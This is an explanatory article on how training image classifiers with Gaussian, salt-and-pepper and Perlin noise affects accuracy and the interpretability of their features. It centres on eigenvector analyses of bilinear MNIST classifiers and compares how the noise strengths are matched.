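# Input noise in training and the interpretability of image classifiers' features

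## Noise augmentation, learned features and interpretability

To train an image classifier with noise augmentation, a programmer randomly changes pixel values in each training image but keeps the image's label. Engineers have used this method since the early 1990s to make neural networks more accurate on images outside the training set. It also changes which patterns in an image the network uses to classify it, and some kinds of noise make those patterns easier for a person to recognise. The three kinds relevant here are Gaussian noise, which adds an independent, normally distributed value to every pixel; impulse noise, which replaces a random share of the pixels with extreme values, such as pure black or white; and spatially correlated noise, which shifts neighbouring pixels by similar amounts, forming smooth patches.

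### How a classifier learns, and how it overfits

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns a score for each class. Its prediction is the class with the highest score. In a neural network, the scores also depend on many adjustable numbers called weights, which start out random. A loss function measures how badly the scores fit the correct label of a training image. The training algorithm calculates how the loss would change with each weight, then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Training usually takes many epochs, each of which is one pass through all the training images.

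The designer wants a low loss on new images, but nobody can compute that loss, so training minimises the average loss over a finite sample. Koistinen and Holmstrom, in *Kernel Regression and Backpropagation Training with Noise*, explain that the weights that minimise this average approach the best overall weights as the sample grows. If the sample is small compared with the number of weights, however, a network can overfit, reaching a tiny loss on its training examples but still doing badly on other images. Good performance on new images is called generalisation, and researchers estimate it by holding back a set of test images.

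Four collections of labelled images supply most of the evidence:

- MNIST holds 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, of which 60,000 are for training.
- Fashion-MNIST has the same size and format, with ten kinds of clothing and accessories in place of the digits.
- CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes of animals and vehicles.
- ImageNet, in its usual version, holds more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

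### Border pixels in a digit classifier

MNIST digits sit in the middle of the frame, and the pixels near the edge are black, with the value zero, in almost every image. Take the simplest possible classifier, in which the score for "seven" is a weighted sum of the 784 pixel values:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇₈₄x₇₈₄

Each training image changes the weight wⱼ in proportion to the pixel value xⱼ, so an image in which pixel j is black does not change it. Suppose that a border pixel is lit in only eleven of the 60,000 training images, and that eight of the eleven are sevens. Only those eleven images affect the pixel's weight for "seven", and training makes it large and positive because that is an easy way to lower the loss on the eight sevens. Sevens do not usually touch the border. These eight have a stray stroke, or their writers placed them badly, and a new image with a mark in the same spot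 will get a higher score for "seven" without good reason.

The same weights are hard to interpret. When all 784 are plotted as an image, bright speckles appear around the border, possibly brighter than the strokes in the middle. The border pixels are zero in nearly every input image, so these weights usually contribute nothing to the score, even though their brightness can make them look like the most important ones.

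Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) found this pattern in MNIST classifiers in *Weight-based Decomposition*. When they trained without any measure against overfitting, the features extracted from the weights looked grainy and had large values at the periphery, which they tentatively attributed to overfitting on outlier images. They then trained with Gaussian noise whose standard deviation was about a third of the signal's. The peripheral values disappeared, and accuracy on held-out images rose from 98.05% to 98.34%. They added noise to every layer's input, not only to the image, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of noisy images.

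*Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, a follow-up by a larger team (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024), suggests that the border values affect what the classifier does and are not just an oddity of the picture. The team used the weights of a classifier trained without noise to build a mask covering only outer pixels that are lit in fewer than 1% of the images. Adding the mask to the inputs caused more errors than a random baseline did, and it shifted classifications towards the digit the team had chosen in advance. Someone who knew of the border weights could therefore exploit them.

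### Training with noise, step by step

The idea of corrupting a network's inputs as a guard against overfitting goes back to Sietsma and Dow in 1991, according to *Lateral Connections in Denoising Autoencoders Support Supervised Learning*. In its present form the procedure runs as follows:

1. Pick a training image and its label.
2. Draw fresh noise, of the chosen kind and strength, for every pixel.
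3. Add the noise to the image or, with impulse noise, overwrite the affected pixels.
4. Compute the loss of the resulting scores against the original label.
5. Update the weights, and return to the first step with another image.
6. When training is over, measure accuracy on test images without noise.

In the border example, Gaussian noise gives the rarely lit pixel a non-zero value in every image, unrelated to the label. A large weight on that pixel then adds a random amount to the score 60,000 times per epoch, which raises the loss on average. Training therefore shrinks the weight, and the eleven odd images no longer determine it alone.

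Noise can also be injected into a network's outputs, hidden layers, weights or gradients, and *Harnessing the Power of Noise*, by Abdolazimi, Jin and colleagues (2024), surveys methods that do this. Noise augmentation disturbs only the image. One reason to leave the labels unchanged is that they are discrete. Koistinen and Holmstrom thought it natural to add noise to both the input and the target when the target is continuous, but only to the input when the target is a class. Output noise is also less useful. *The Effects of Adding Noise During Backpropagation Training on a Generalization Performance* shows by derivation that weak noise on a network's outputs only adds a constant to the loss and so cannot improve generalisation, whereas noise on the inputs favours outputs that vary smoothly with the input.

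That smoothness is also the usual explanation of why the method works. Reed and Marks (1999) write in their textbook *Neural Smithing* that training with a little input noise "embodies a smoothness assumption", meaning that slightly different inputs should give approximately the same output. The assumption is safe for handwritten digits, since a seven with faint noise added is still a seven. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, connected the practice to regularisation, which means changing training to discourage overfitting, often by adding a penalty to the loss.

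Drawing fresh noise at the second step matters because a network can memorise a fixed noisy image much as it memorises a clean one. Koistinen and Holmstrom instead made ten noisy vectors for every original example and trained on that fixed set. In *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs* (2026), Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues kept the noise fixed across epochs in most of their experiments and redrew it at every access in others. Reed and Marks point out that fresh noise makes the measured error fluctuate from one moment to the next, which can disrupt training algorithms that adjust their step size to recent changes in the error.

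How much noise to add is a separate decision. In one test, Koistinen and Holmstrom trained a network with 44 weights to separate two overlapping classes of points with four coordinates each. They chose the noise strength by cross-validation, checking candidate strengths against examples left out of training.

| Original training examples | Error without noise | Error with noise |
|---|---|---|
| 44 | 28.1% | 18.9% |
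| 88 | 26.4% | 16.3% |
| 176 | 21.0% | 14.5% |

The lowest possible error rate on this problem is 11.6%, so the noise removed more than half of the avoidable error in each row. The task suits the method unusually well because there are few examples and the network has as many weights as the smallest training set has points. Even so, the two researchers warned against choosing the noise strength blindly.

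### Three places to look for a feature

"Feature" here means a pattern that the classifier responds to. Researchers read features from a network's weights, hidden units or input gradients, and a claim about one may not hold for the others.

Weights are the most direct source, but in most networks only those of the first layer line up with pixels and make a picture. The MNIST studies by Pearce and his co-workers get round this with a bilinear layer, which multiplies two linear maps of its input element by element. The score for a digit then comes out as a sum of terms of the form

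λ(v · x)²

where x is the image, v is a pattern of the same size as the image, and λ is a number that says how strongly the pattern counts, and whether for or against the digit. Each v can go on the page as a picture, and no test images are needed to find it. The border speckles in their classifiers are large entries of v.

A hidden unit is an intermediate value that the network computes between pixels and scores. To interpret one, researchers typically collect the images that make its value largest and look for what they have in common. A unit that responded mainly to a border pixel would stay near zero on almost all of MNIST, and its top images would be a few badly placed digits with little else in common.

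The input gradient is computed for a single image and measures how much a class score would change per small change in each pixel. Researchers often display it as a saliency map, an image that marks how much each pixel matters to a prediction. For the weighted sum above, the gradient is the list of weights. For one bilinear term, it is 2λ(v · x)v, the pattern v scaled by how well the image matches it. A border-heavy v will therefore highlight the border of the saliency map even when the digit is well centred and the image's black border contributed nothing to the score. The map correctly shows how changing those pixels would affect the score, but it does not explain why the classifier gave its answer.

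Interpretability therefore has to mean the degree to which a person can correctly say what a feature responds to and what it does in the classifier, not just whether it yields a pleasing picture. Many papers use a weaker standard. For example, Pearce and colleagues say they use "feature" loosely, for directions inside the network that appear interpretable.

### A clearer model or a clearer picture

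Noise augmentation can remove distracting border speckles by changing the classifier. Cropping the frame or smoothing the values changes only the method that draws the picture. Both approaches can produce a clean image of a seven, but cropping doesn't change the classifier's weights, so a mask on the border pixels will cause the same mistakes as before.

Most tools for explaining image classifiers belong to the second group. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) describes them as post hoc, meaning that they are applied after training and don't affect what the model has learned. Some of these tools also use noise. A common technique adds noise to many copies of one image, computes the input gradient for each copy and averages the results. The averaged map looks smoother, but the classifier is unchanged. The 2026 paper's own method belongs to the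 first group because it trains the classifier on both unmasked images and versions with parts hidden by noise.

To find out how noise augmentation affects a model, researchers have to apply the same explanation method, with the same settings, to a classifier trained with noise and one trained without it. If the method changes along with the training, they can't tell which of the two made the explanation images cleaner.

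### Readable features and accurate ones

In the border example, readability and accuracy improved together because the weights that confused the viewer also generalised badly. With heavier noise, the two may no longer improve together. Tahmassebpur and colleagues replaced each training pixel, with probability p, by a random grey value and tested on clean images. At p = 0.75 a person can hardly recognise the training images, yet the networks correctly classified roughly 80% to 90% of MNIST test digits and 70% to 80% of Fashion-MNIST test images. The team showed mathematically that, as the training images approach pure noise, a very wide network reduces to picking the class whose average training image most resembles the test image. Networks of ordinary width followed this rule closely once p reached about 0.9.

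Few neural networks are as easy to understand as that one, which has only one template per class to explain. But it classifies digits far less accurately than the small networks that pass 98%. Making a network both interpretable and accurate has to involve weaker noise than that network was trained with, and the best strength may depend on the kind of noise.

Few studies directly compare which kinds of noise make a classifier's features easier to interpret and how much they reduce accuracy. Pearce and colleagues include a short comparison on small image classifiers, in which Gaussian noise did best, but they judged the features largely by looking at them. A different measure could change the ranking, because a feature can be sparse, with only a few pixels far from zero, and still be impossible to name. Similarly, a gradient that resembles the object in the photograph may reveal little about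 how the network distinguishes that object from similar ones.

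## How the three kinds of noise are generated and matched in strength

The strength of each noise could also change the ranking. Programmers set Gaussian noise by its standard deviation σ, impulse noise by the share p of pixels it replaces, and Perlin noise, a common form of spatially correlated noise, by a patch size and an amplitude. These settings have no common unit, so a classifier trained at σ = 0.1 may differ from one trained at p = 0.1 simply because one received much more noise.

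The three kinds of noise can be compared by the change they make to each pixel, which is the noisy value minus the original on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Over many draws, this change has a mean and a variance, which measures the spread around the mean. The mean squared change, the usual measure of size, equals the variance plus the square of the mean. The changes in two pixels also have a covariance, which is positive if the noise tends to change both in the same direction. The covariance matrix Σ has the variances on its diagonal and the covariances elsewhere. For an MNIST digit, it has 784 rows and 784 columns.

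### Gaussian noise

The draw for each pixel has mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Because the draws are independent, all covariances are zero:

Σ = σ²I

Here I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The mean squared change is σ² at every pixel of every image.

Papers state σ on different scales. *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks and Noisy Images* (Nazaré, Paranhos da Costa and colleagues) uses values from 10 to 50 on the 0-to-255 scale of image files, or about 0.04 to 0.20 on the scale used here. Pearce and colleagues give their default noise a "norm" of 0.5 and put the norm of an average digit at about 0.3. A norm is usually the square root of the sum of squared values, but by that definition a single white pixel would give a digit a norm of at least 1. Their figures are presumably averages per pixel, which would make the default σ about 0.5.

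### Salt-and-pepper noise

In this form of impulse noise, every pixel has the same probability p of replacement, and black and white are equally likely. A pixel of value x therefore changes by −x with probability p/2, by 1 − x with probability p/2, and otherwise not at all. Averaging over these cases gives:

mean change = p(1/2 − x)

mean squared change = p(x² + (1 − x)²)/2

Both depend on x, so the noise depends on the image. Dark pixels become brighter on average and bright ones darker, and only mid-grey pixels have a mean change of zero. The average of many noisy copies is the original image with its contrast reduced by the fraction p. For a given image, the covariances between pixels are zero because the program treats each pixel separately, but the variances differ from pixel to pixel.

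With p = 0.1, the formulas give the following values. The last column is the σ at which Gaussian noise has the same mean squared change.

| Pixel value x | Mean change | Mean squared change | Matching σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (black) | +0.05 | 0.050 | 0.22 |
| 0.25 | +0.025 | 0.031 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.16 |
| 1 (white) | −0.05 | 0.050 | 0.22 |

No single σ matches the noise strength at every pixel of a photograph with many shades of grey, so an experimenter has to match the average strength over the dataset.

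### A 28 by 28 digit with p = 0.1

The noise replaces about 78 of the 784 pixels. It sets about 39 to white and 39 to black, but most of the image is already black, so many of the pixels set to black don't change. The result is mainly white specks on the background and a few holes in the strokes.

Salt-and-pepper noise can change a black pixel only by 1, and 1 squared is 1, so the mean change and the mean squared change are both 0.05. Gaussian noise with σ² = 0.05 (σ ≈ 0.22) matches the mean squared change but not the mean. On an entirely black image, the salt-and-pepper noise raises the sum of all pixel values by about 39 on average, with a standard deviation of 6. The Gaussian noise has nearly the same spread but doesn't change the sum on average. Training with the salt-and-pepper noise therefore uses digits that are consistently brighter than the clean ones in the test.

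Nazaré and colleagues measured noise strength as a peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels (dB), which is 10 log₁₀(1/mean squared change) on the scale used here, so higher values mean weaker noise. On MNIST, salt-and-pepper noise at p = 0.1 gave 13.44 dB, a mean squared change of 0.045, which is close to the formula's value. At p = 0.5, the measured change was 0.17, but the formula gives 0.25 for a black pixel. Their program may have picked some pixels twice, which would lower the share it replaced.

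All five salt-and-pepper settings used on MNIST were stronger than all five Gaussian settings. Comparing the two groups of classifiers without checking noise strength would therefore confuse the effect of the kind of noise with the effect of its strength.

### Perlin noise

Ken Perlin developed this noise in 1983 for computer graphics, where artists use it to draw natural-looking textures. For a flat image, the algorithm works as follows:

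1. Lay a coarse grid over the image, for example with cells seven pixels wide, and give each grid point an arrow of fixed length in a random direction. Graphics programmers call the arrow a gradient, but it has nothing to do with a classifier's input gradient.
2. For each pixel, find the four corners of its cell and the offset from each corner to the pixel.
3. Take the dot product of each corner's arrow with its offset, multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. It is positive if the pixel lies in the direction of the arrow and negative if it lies the opposite way.
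4. Blend the four numbers smoothly according to the pixel's position in the cell.
5. Multiply the result by the chosen amplitude and add it to the pixel.

*Implementing Improved Perlin Noise* recommends blending with the curve 6t⁵ − 15t⁴ + 10t³, where t runs from 0 to 1 across the cell. Perlin's earlier curve, 3t² − 2t³, could leave visible traces of the grid on rendered surfaces.

The noise has a mean of zero because an arrow is as likely to point in any direction as in the opposite one. Nearby pixels usually have positive covariance, but pixels just on opposite sides of a grid point have negative covariance because the arrow there points towards one and away from the other. Pixels whose cells share no corner have zero covariance. The noise is zero at a grid point because the offset is zero there, so a pixel exactly on a grid point never receives noise if the grid stays in the same place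 for every training image. Shifting the grid at random avoids this.

Programmers often add finer layers, called octaves, to the first. Each octave has patches half as wide as the one before and, in Perlin's original scheme, half the weight. Three independent octaves with weights 1, 1/2 and 1/4 have 1.31 times the variance of the first alone, so programmers have to reduce the amplitude to keep the strength the same. The simplest way to match Perlin noise to another kind is to generate many samples, measure their mean squared value and rescale them.

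### Other correlated noise

Blurring Gaussian noise also produces patches. If the program replaces each value with the average of the 3 by 3 square centered on it, side-by-side pixels share six of their nine draws, so their covariance is two-thirds of their variance. The blur also cuts the variance to a ninth, so the programmer must multiply the blurred noise by three to restore its original strength.

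Other methods start from spatial frequencies. A Fourier transform writes an image as a sum of waves, and a wave's spatial frequency is the number of light-dark cycles it makes across the image. The power spectrum gives the squared size of each wave. In *1/f noise*, power is inversely proportional to frequency. *Generating noise with different power spectra laws* describes how to make it by giving random waves the desired sizes and inverting the Fourier transform. Phase-scrambled noise is typically made from a photograph by shifting each wave by a random amount, which destroys the objects but keeps the power spectrum. *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur* reports tests of neural networks and people on objects in phase-scrambled noise and in Gaussian noise.

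### Where the noise lies in the spectrum

Lagae, Lefebvre and colleagues explain in *A Survey of Procedural Noise Functions* that the power spectrum is the Fourier transform of the autocorrelation, which describes how noise values at two points vary together. If the values are uncorrelated, the power spreads evenly over all frequencies, which is why independent Gaussian noise is also called white noise. Salt-and-pepper noise on a uniform background also has an even spectrum, except for extra power at frequency zero due to its non-zero mean.

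Correlated noise usually has most of its power at low frequencies. A simple example is block noise, made by dividing a 28 by 28 image into sixteen blocks of 7 by 7 pixels and adding a separate random number to all the pixels in each block. Of the image's 784 frequencies, 49 have at most three cycles in each direction. These 49 contain 6% of the power of white noise and 83% of the power of block noise. Perlin noise has most of its power near one frequency, which depends on the grid spacing, although Lagae and colleagues found that it is only weakly confined to frequencies near it.

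*Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) notes that low frequencies dominate natural images too. White noise therefore mostly disturbs fine detail, whereas correlated noise overlaps with the broad shapes that make up much of the picture. The covariances also affect training, because each matrix penalises different weights.

### Clipping

Gaussian and Perlin noise can push a pixel below 0 or above 1, but salt-and-pepper noise cannot. Some programs clip the out-of-range values, setting those below 0 to 0 and those above 1 to 1, while others pass them to the network unchanged.

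On a black pixel, clipping sets every negative draw to zero, which halves the mean squared change of Gaussian noise and raises its mean from zero to about 0.4σ. In the digit example, the mean squared change at σ = 0.22 drops from 0.05 to 0.025, and the programmer has to increase σ to about 0.32 to restore the match. The clipped noise then brightens a black pixel by 0.13 on average, more than the salt-and-pepper noise does. With Perlin noise, clipping removes whole negative patches from a black background.

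Clipping seems to have weakened the Gaussian noise used by Nazaré and colleagues, although they do not mention it. At σ = 50, unclipped noise would have a signal-to-noise ratio of 14.15 dB, but they measured 16.96 dB on MNIST, so the mean squared noise was about half what it would have been without clipping. On CIFAR-10, where fewer pixels are close to black or white, it was only about a sixth lower.

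### Equal size and unequal difficulty

Two noises with the same mean squared change can still differ in how hard they make images to classify. On a uniform mid-grey image, salt-and-pepper noise at p = 0.1 and Gaussian noise at σ = 0.16 have the same mean, covariance matrix and power spectrum. But salt-and-pepper noise leaves nine pixels in ten unchanged and makes the others easy to spot, while Gaussian noise alters every pixel a little. The mean and covariances determine a noise completely only if it is normally distributed, and salt-and-pepper noise is far from normal.

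Nazaré and colleagues trained a separate network on each noisy version of CIFAR-10 and tested it on images with the same noise. Gaussian noise at σ = 50 and salt-and-pepper noise at p = 0.1 were almost equally strong, at 14.95 and 15.23 dB, but accuracy was 66.1% with Gaussian noise and 72.3% with salt-and-pepper noise. Even at p = 0.2, where salt-and-pepper noise had about 1.8 times the mean squared change of the Gaussian noise, accuracy was higher, at 69.0%. One likely reason is that the corrupted pixels can be estimated from the untouched ones. Replacing each pixel with the median of its 3 by 3 neighbourhood improved the images at p = 0.1 from 15.23 to 25.89 dB, whereas the team's denoising method for Gaussian noise improved the σ = 50 images only to 19.49 dB.

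With correlated noise, the difficulty depends on which pixels the classifier combines. Suppose the block noise described above has the same mean squared change as Gaussian noise at σ = 0.22. A hidden unit that adds up all 784 pixels varies with a standard deviation of 6 under Gaussian noise and 44 under block noise. A unit that subtracts one pixel from its neighbour in the same block varies with a standard deviation of 0.32 under Gaussian noise and doesn't vary at all under block noise, because the two changes cancel.

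*Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (2019) separates frequency from strength by adding noise at one frequency and orientation at a time, always with the same total size, and recording the error for each. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) reports that a classifier trained without noise was highly sensitive to disturbances at all but the lowest frequencies. Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021) found in *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses* that, unlike human viewers, standard networks were unusually susceptible to white noise and less impaired by spatially correlated noise. An experimenter therefore cannot judge by eye whether two noises are equally hard for a network.

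Matching the mean squared change is a reasonable start, but a fair comparison also requires testing each kind of noise at several strengths. Pearce and colleagues vary the strength of their Gaussian noise, but they don't state the strengths of the salt-and-pepper or Perlin noise in their written comparison of the three kinds.

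## A direct comparison of noise types in digit classifiers

Pearce and colleagues compared the three kinds of noise in an appendix to their paper for ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. They found that Gaussian noise gave small image classifiers the best trade-off between interpretable features and accuracy. Salt-and-pepper noise lowered both interpretability and accuracy, and Perlin noise did worst and didn't fix the overfitting. The paper reports this ranking in a few sentences, without accuracy figures or pictures for the salt-and-pepper and Perlin classifiers. It includes both for Gaussian noise and several other ways of preventing overfitting, which helps in judging how far to trust the ranking.

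### From weights to pictures

The classifier has three parts. An embedding turns the 784 pixel values x into 512 numbers z, each a weighted sum of the pixels. In the bilinear layer, each of 512 hidden units computes two weighted sums of z, with separate weights, and multiplies them. The last part computes a score for each of the ten digits as a weighted sum of the hidden units, with different weights for each digit.

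Each score is therefore a sum of products of two entries of z. The researchers collect the coefficients for one digit in a table with 512 rows and 512 columns, called the interaction matrix Q:

score = sum of Qᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ over all i and j

Since zᵢzⱼ equals zⱼzᵢ, only the total of Qᵢⱼ and Qⱼᵢ affects the score, and the researchers can split it equally between the two entries. That makes Q symmetric. Every symmetric matrix has an eigendecomposition, which here consists of 512 patterns v, all of length one and at right angles to each other, and a number λ for each pattern, such that:

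score = λ₁(v₁ · z)² + λ₂(v₂ · z)² + … + λ₅₁₂(v₅₁₂ · z)²

The patterns are the eigenvectors of Q and the numbers are its eigenvalues. The formula gives exactly the same score as the original weights for every image.

A case with two pixels and no embedding shows how the decomposition works. Suppose the score is simply x₁x₂, the product of the two pixel values. Then Q has zeros on the diagonal and 1/2 in the other two places. Its eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue 1/2, and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue −1/2, so the score becomes:

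x₁x₂ = (x₁ + x₂)²/4 − (x₁ − x₂)²/4

The first term grows with the total brightness of the two pixels, and the second, which is subtracted from it, grows with the difference between them. If both pixels are white, the first term is 1 and the second is 0. If only one is white, both terms are 1/4 and they cancel.

In the real classifier, the entries of an eigenvector refer to z, not to pixels, so the researchers use the embedding weights to convert each eigenvector into a pattern of 784 pixel values. In the shorter form λ(v · x)², v stands for this pattern. They plot its positive values in blue and its negative values in red. Swapping the colours makes no difference because the formula squares v · x. An image produces a large term if it overlaps strongly with either the blue regions or the red regions, but overlap with both cancels out.

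Because the pictures come from the weights alone, any difference between the pictures of two classifiers with the same architecture comes from their training.

### A few strokes per digit

Few of the 512 eigenvalues for each digit are far from zero. For the digit 5, they range from −0.18 to 0.14. Pearce and colleagues describe the first two positive eigenvectors as detectors for the horizontal stroke at the top of a 5, in slightly different positions, and the next two as detectors for the bottom part. Negative eigenvectors count against a digit, and the strongest one for 4 contains a stroke that would turn a 4 into a 9. In classifiers trained on Fashion-MNIST, the top eigenvectors respond to edges, such as the gap between the legs of a pair of trousers.

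These patterns recur across training runs. The researchers compared top eigenvectors from repeated runs by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for unrelated ones, and found values between 0.8 and 0.9. The other eigenvectors hardly affect the predictions. Removing all but a handful per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%.

In one test, Pearce and colleagues knew in advance what a correct interpretation would be. They trained a bilinear classifier to output "true" if an image resembled a particular handwritten 1 or its photographic negative, and "false" otherwise. The decomposition gave one large eigenvalue, and its eigenvector computed exactly this similarity, with the blue region matching the target and the red region matching the negative. Two weaker eigenvectors seemed to overfit the training images, and they report that these disappeared with more regularisation.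 This is good evidence that pictures of eigenvectors can show what a classifier does, but the task was much simpler than recognising ten digits, and the test did not compare kinds of noise.

### Gaussian noise at five strengths

In their main noise experiment, Pearce and colleagues trained classifiers with Gaussian noise at five strengths, from norm 0 to norm 1. Test accuracy was 97.6% without noise, 98.1% at each of the next two strengths, 97.8% at the fourth and 97.2% at the strongest. Without noise, the top eigenvector had large values at outlying pixels. With stronger noise, the eigenvectors looked more like digits.

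By this account, the pictures kept improving after accuracy had started to fall. But the changes in accuracy were small. On MNIST's 10,000 test images, the best noise led to about 50 fewer errors than training without noise, and the strongest noise led to about 40 more. The researchers report one accuracy for each strength and no range over repeated runs, so the difference between 98.1% and 97.8%, about 30 images, could be partly due to chance.

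Two details support the earlier reading of the norm as the standard deviation per pixel, σ. MNIST's pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.31, close to the norm of an average digit. The paper also gives the noise in another experiment as a standard deviation, with values of 0.15 and 0.3. If this reading is right, the default noise of 0.5 is stronger than the signal.

It would also take a lot of salt-and-pepper noise to match the default Gaussian noise at σ = 0.5, which has a mean squared change of 0.25. Averaged over MNIST's pixels, salt-and-pepper noise has a mean squared change of about 0.48p, where p is the fraction of pixels replaced. Matching the default would therefore require a p of about 0.52, or roughly half the image. At p = 0.1, the mean squared change would be only about a fifth of the default's.

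### Salt-and-pepper and Perlin noise

Pearce and colleagues report lower accuracy and lower interpretability for salt-and-pepper noise, presumably compared with Gaussian noise. The classifier may still have been better than one trained without noise, and a different p might have removed the difference. Without the noise strength and the accuracy figures, a reader can't tell whether salt-and-pepper noise is a poor choice for digits or the researchers used too much or too little of it.

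Perlin noise evidently failed to remove stray weights on rarely lit pixels, which were the main sign of overfitting in these classifiers. The researchers don't explain this result, but one possible reason is that smooth noise, like the block noise described earlier, largely cancels out in a feature that compares neighbouring pixels.

### Shifting, rotating and blurring the images

Other changes to the training images affected the features differently. Translation, which shifts each digit by a random distance, stretched and smoothed the features. With shifts of up to seven pixels, the same stroke appeared in several eigenvectors at different positions, which increased the number of important eigenvectors. Rotation made the features broader, and blur made them slightly smoother. None of the three stopped the classifier from overfitting near the edge, where the stray weights became smooth patches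 instead of speckles.

Pearce and colleagues also combined each of these changes with Gaussian noise. The table shows some of the resulting accuracies.

| Change to the training images | Without noise | With Gaussian noise of norm 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | 98.1% |
| Translation, mildest setting | 98.0% | 98.2% |
| Translation by up to 7 pixels | 96.8% | 96.7% |
| Rotation, middle setting | 98.0% | 98.0% |
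| Rotation by up to 40 degrees | 97.5% | 97.4% |
| Blur, strongest setting | 97.0% | 97.8% |

Without any noise, mild translation or moderate rotation raised accuracy to 98.0%, almost as high as noise alone did. But according to the researchers, both left overfitted patches near the edge, while Gaussian noise removed them. A gain in accuracy is therefore not a reliable sign that the features have become easier to read, even on a dataset where noise improves both accuracy and readability.

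The gains also aren't additive. Noise added half a percentage point to the plain classifier's accuracy but nothing to that of a classifier trained with moderate rotation. Its largest gain in the table was 0.8 points, with the strongest blur.

### Noise inside the network, dropout and weight decay

Pearce and colleagues tried three further methods that leave the training images unchanged. The first, adding Gaussian noise to the activations (the values inside the network), had no measurable effect. The second, dropout, switches off a random share of the hidden units at each training step. It made no visible difference either, and overfitting persisted even when more than half the units were switched off. The researchers suspect that both results could change in deeper or larger networks.

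Weight decay, the third method, shrinks every weight slightly at each update. It pushed many small eigenvalues to zero but hardly changed the eigenvectors, whereas noise changes what they look like. Weight decay therefore leaves fewer patterns to examine for a person who wants to understand the whole classifier.

### Counting the pixels and eigenvectors that matter

To back up these impressions with numbers, the researchers used (L1/L2)², which measures roughly how many values in a list are far from zero. L1 is the sum of the absolute values, and L2 is the square root of the sum of the squares. A lower result means a sparser list. For the list (1, 1, 1, 1), L1 is 4 and L2 is 2, so the measure is 4. For (1, 0, 0, 0), it is 1. Small values count only in part, so (1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) gives about 1.6.

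The measure can be applied to an eigenvector's pixel values to estimate how many pixels the pattern uses, or to a digit's eigenvalues to estimate how many eigenvectors matter. Pearce and colleagues calculated both for classifiers trained with different amounts of Gaussian noise and weight decay, and plotted the results as two heat maps. The caption swaps the two maps, but the maps' titles agree with the written analysis.

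Noise made the pixel values of the top five eigenvectors sparser, and weight decay had little effect on them. The sparser patterns were less cluttered, but even the sparsest covered more than a third of the image, since the heat map's scale runs from 280 to 400 pixels. A pattern of 784 independent, normally distributed values would score about 500.

The paper contradicts itself about the eigenvalues. In the appendix, the researchers write that noise increased the number of important eigenvectors and weight decay reduced it. In the main text, they cite the same appendix for the claim that stronger noise leads to a "lower-rank eigenvalue spectrum", which would mean fewer important eigenvectors. The two claims can't both be true in general. The effect of noise might depend on the amount of weight decay, but the researchers don't suggest this. The appendix is the better guide because it discusses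 the measurements directly.

If the appendix is right, noise makes each picture clearer, but a person has to look at more pictures to understand how the classifier scores a digit. The researchers' default settings combine noise with weight decay, which should partly offset that increase.

They applied the measure only to Gaussian noise. Applying it to classifiers trained with salt-and-pepper and Perlin noise would have given the ranking some numerical support, but would not have fully tested interpretability. For example, an eigenvector concentrated on a single border pixel would have the lowest possible score, 1, and would be a clear case of overfitting.

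### Noise at every layer

In their earlier workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues removed the border weights and gained about 0.3 percentage points of accuracy with Gaussian noise at every layer. They took the idea of adding noise from Bricken and colleagues, who had found that it leads to sparse features in autoencoders, networks that learn to reconstruct their input.

Adding weight decay to training with noise made the features even clearer, but it removed the whole gain in accuracy that noise alone had produced. The classifier trained with both methods was as accurate as the one trained with neither.

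Weight decay reduced the fine speckle in the pictures in the workshop paper but hardly affected the eigenvectors in the later one. The training settings may explain the difference. The workshop classifiers processed 100 images per update and the later ones 2,048, so the earlier training had about 600 updates per epoch and the later training about 30. Weight decay acts at every update. With the published settings and the starting learning rate, it would shrink a weight by about 26% per epoch in the workshop paper and about 3% in the later one if nothing else changed the weight.

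Noise on the image was probably the main cause of the workshop result, since noise on the activations had no measurable effect in the later paper. The image noise was fairly weak, with a σ of about 0.1 for a typical digit.

If Gaussian noise at σ = 0.1 is enough to remove the border weights, even modest Perlin noise should have had some effect on them. Perlin noise is then more likely to have failed because it is smooth than because its amplitude was too low. This argument is indirect, because the two papers used different network sizes and training settings, and it would not hold if the Perlin noise had been extremely faint.

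Comparing the two papers also gives reason for caution about small differences in accuracy. The workshop classifier without any regularisation reached 98.05%, nearly the same as the best noise-trained classifier in the series of five strengths. Network size and training schedule can evidently shift accuracy as much as noise does, so changing either could reverse a narrow ranking of noise types.

### What a digit-like picture leaves out

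In *Bilinear Decomposition*, a summary of their work for a wider audience, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) describe their study of regularisation and augmentation as qualitative. "More interpretable" in their ranking mostly means that a pattern looked more like a digit or a stroke and had fewer stray pixels, because they did not ask other people to say what a feature responds to and then check the answers.

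A pattern can look right and still be misleading. In the workshop paper, the strongest positive eigenvector for the digit 1 responded most to images of the digit 4. Pearce and colleagues expect a negative eigenvector, which detects horizontal lines in the middle of the image, to cancel this response. Another eigenvector for 1 combined 1s of different slopes in its blue and red regions. Someone who saw only the strongest eigenvector's picture, or who named each picture after its digit, would misunderstand these features.

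Individual predictions can also depend on patterns that count against a digit. Pearce and colleagues examined a badly drawn 5 that matched the positive eigenvectors for 5, 6 and 8 about equally well. The classifier got it right only because the negative eigenvectors lowered the scores for 6 and 8 more than the score for 5. The researchers found negative eigenvectors somewhat less intuitive than positive ones.

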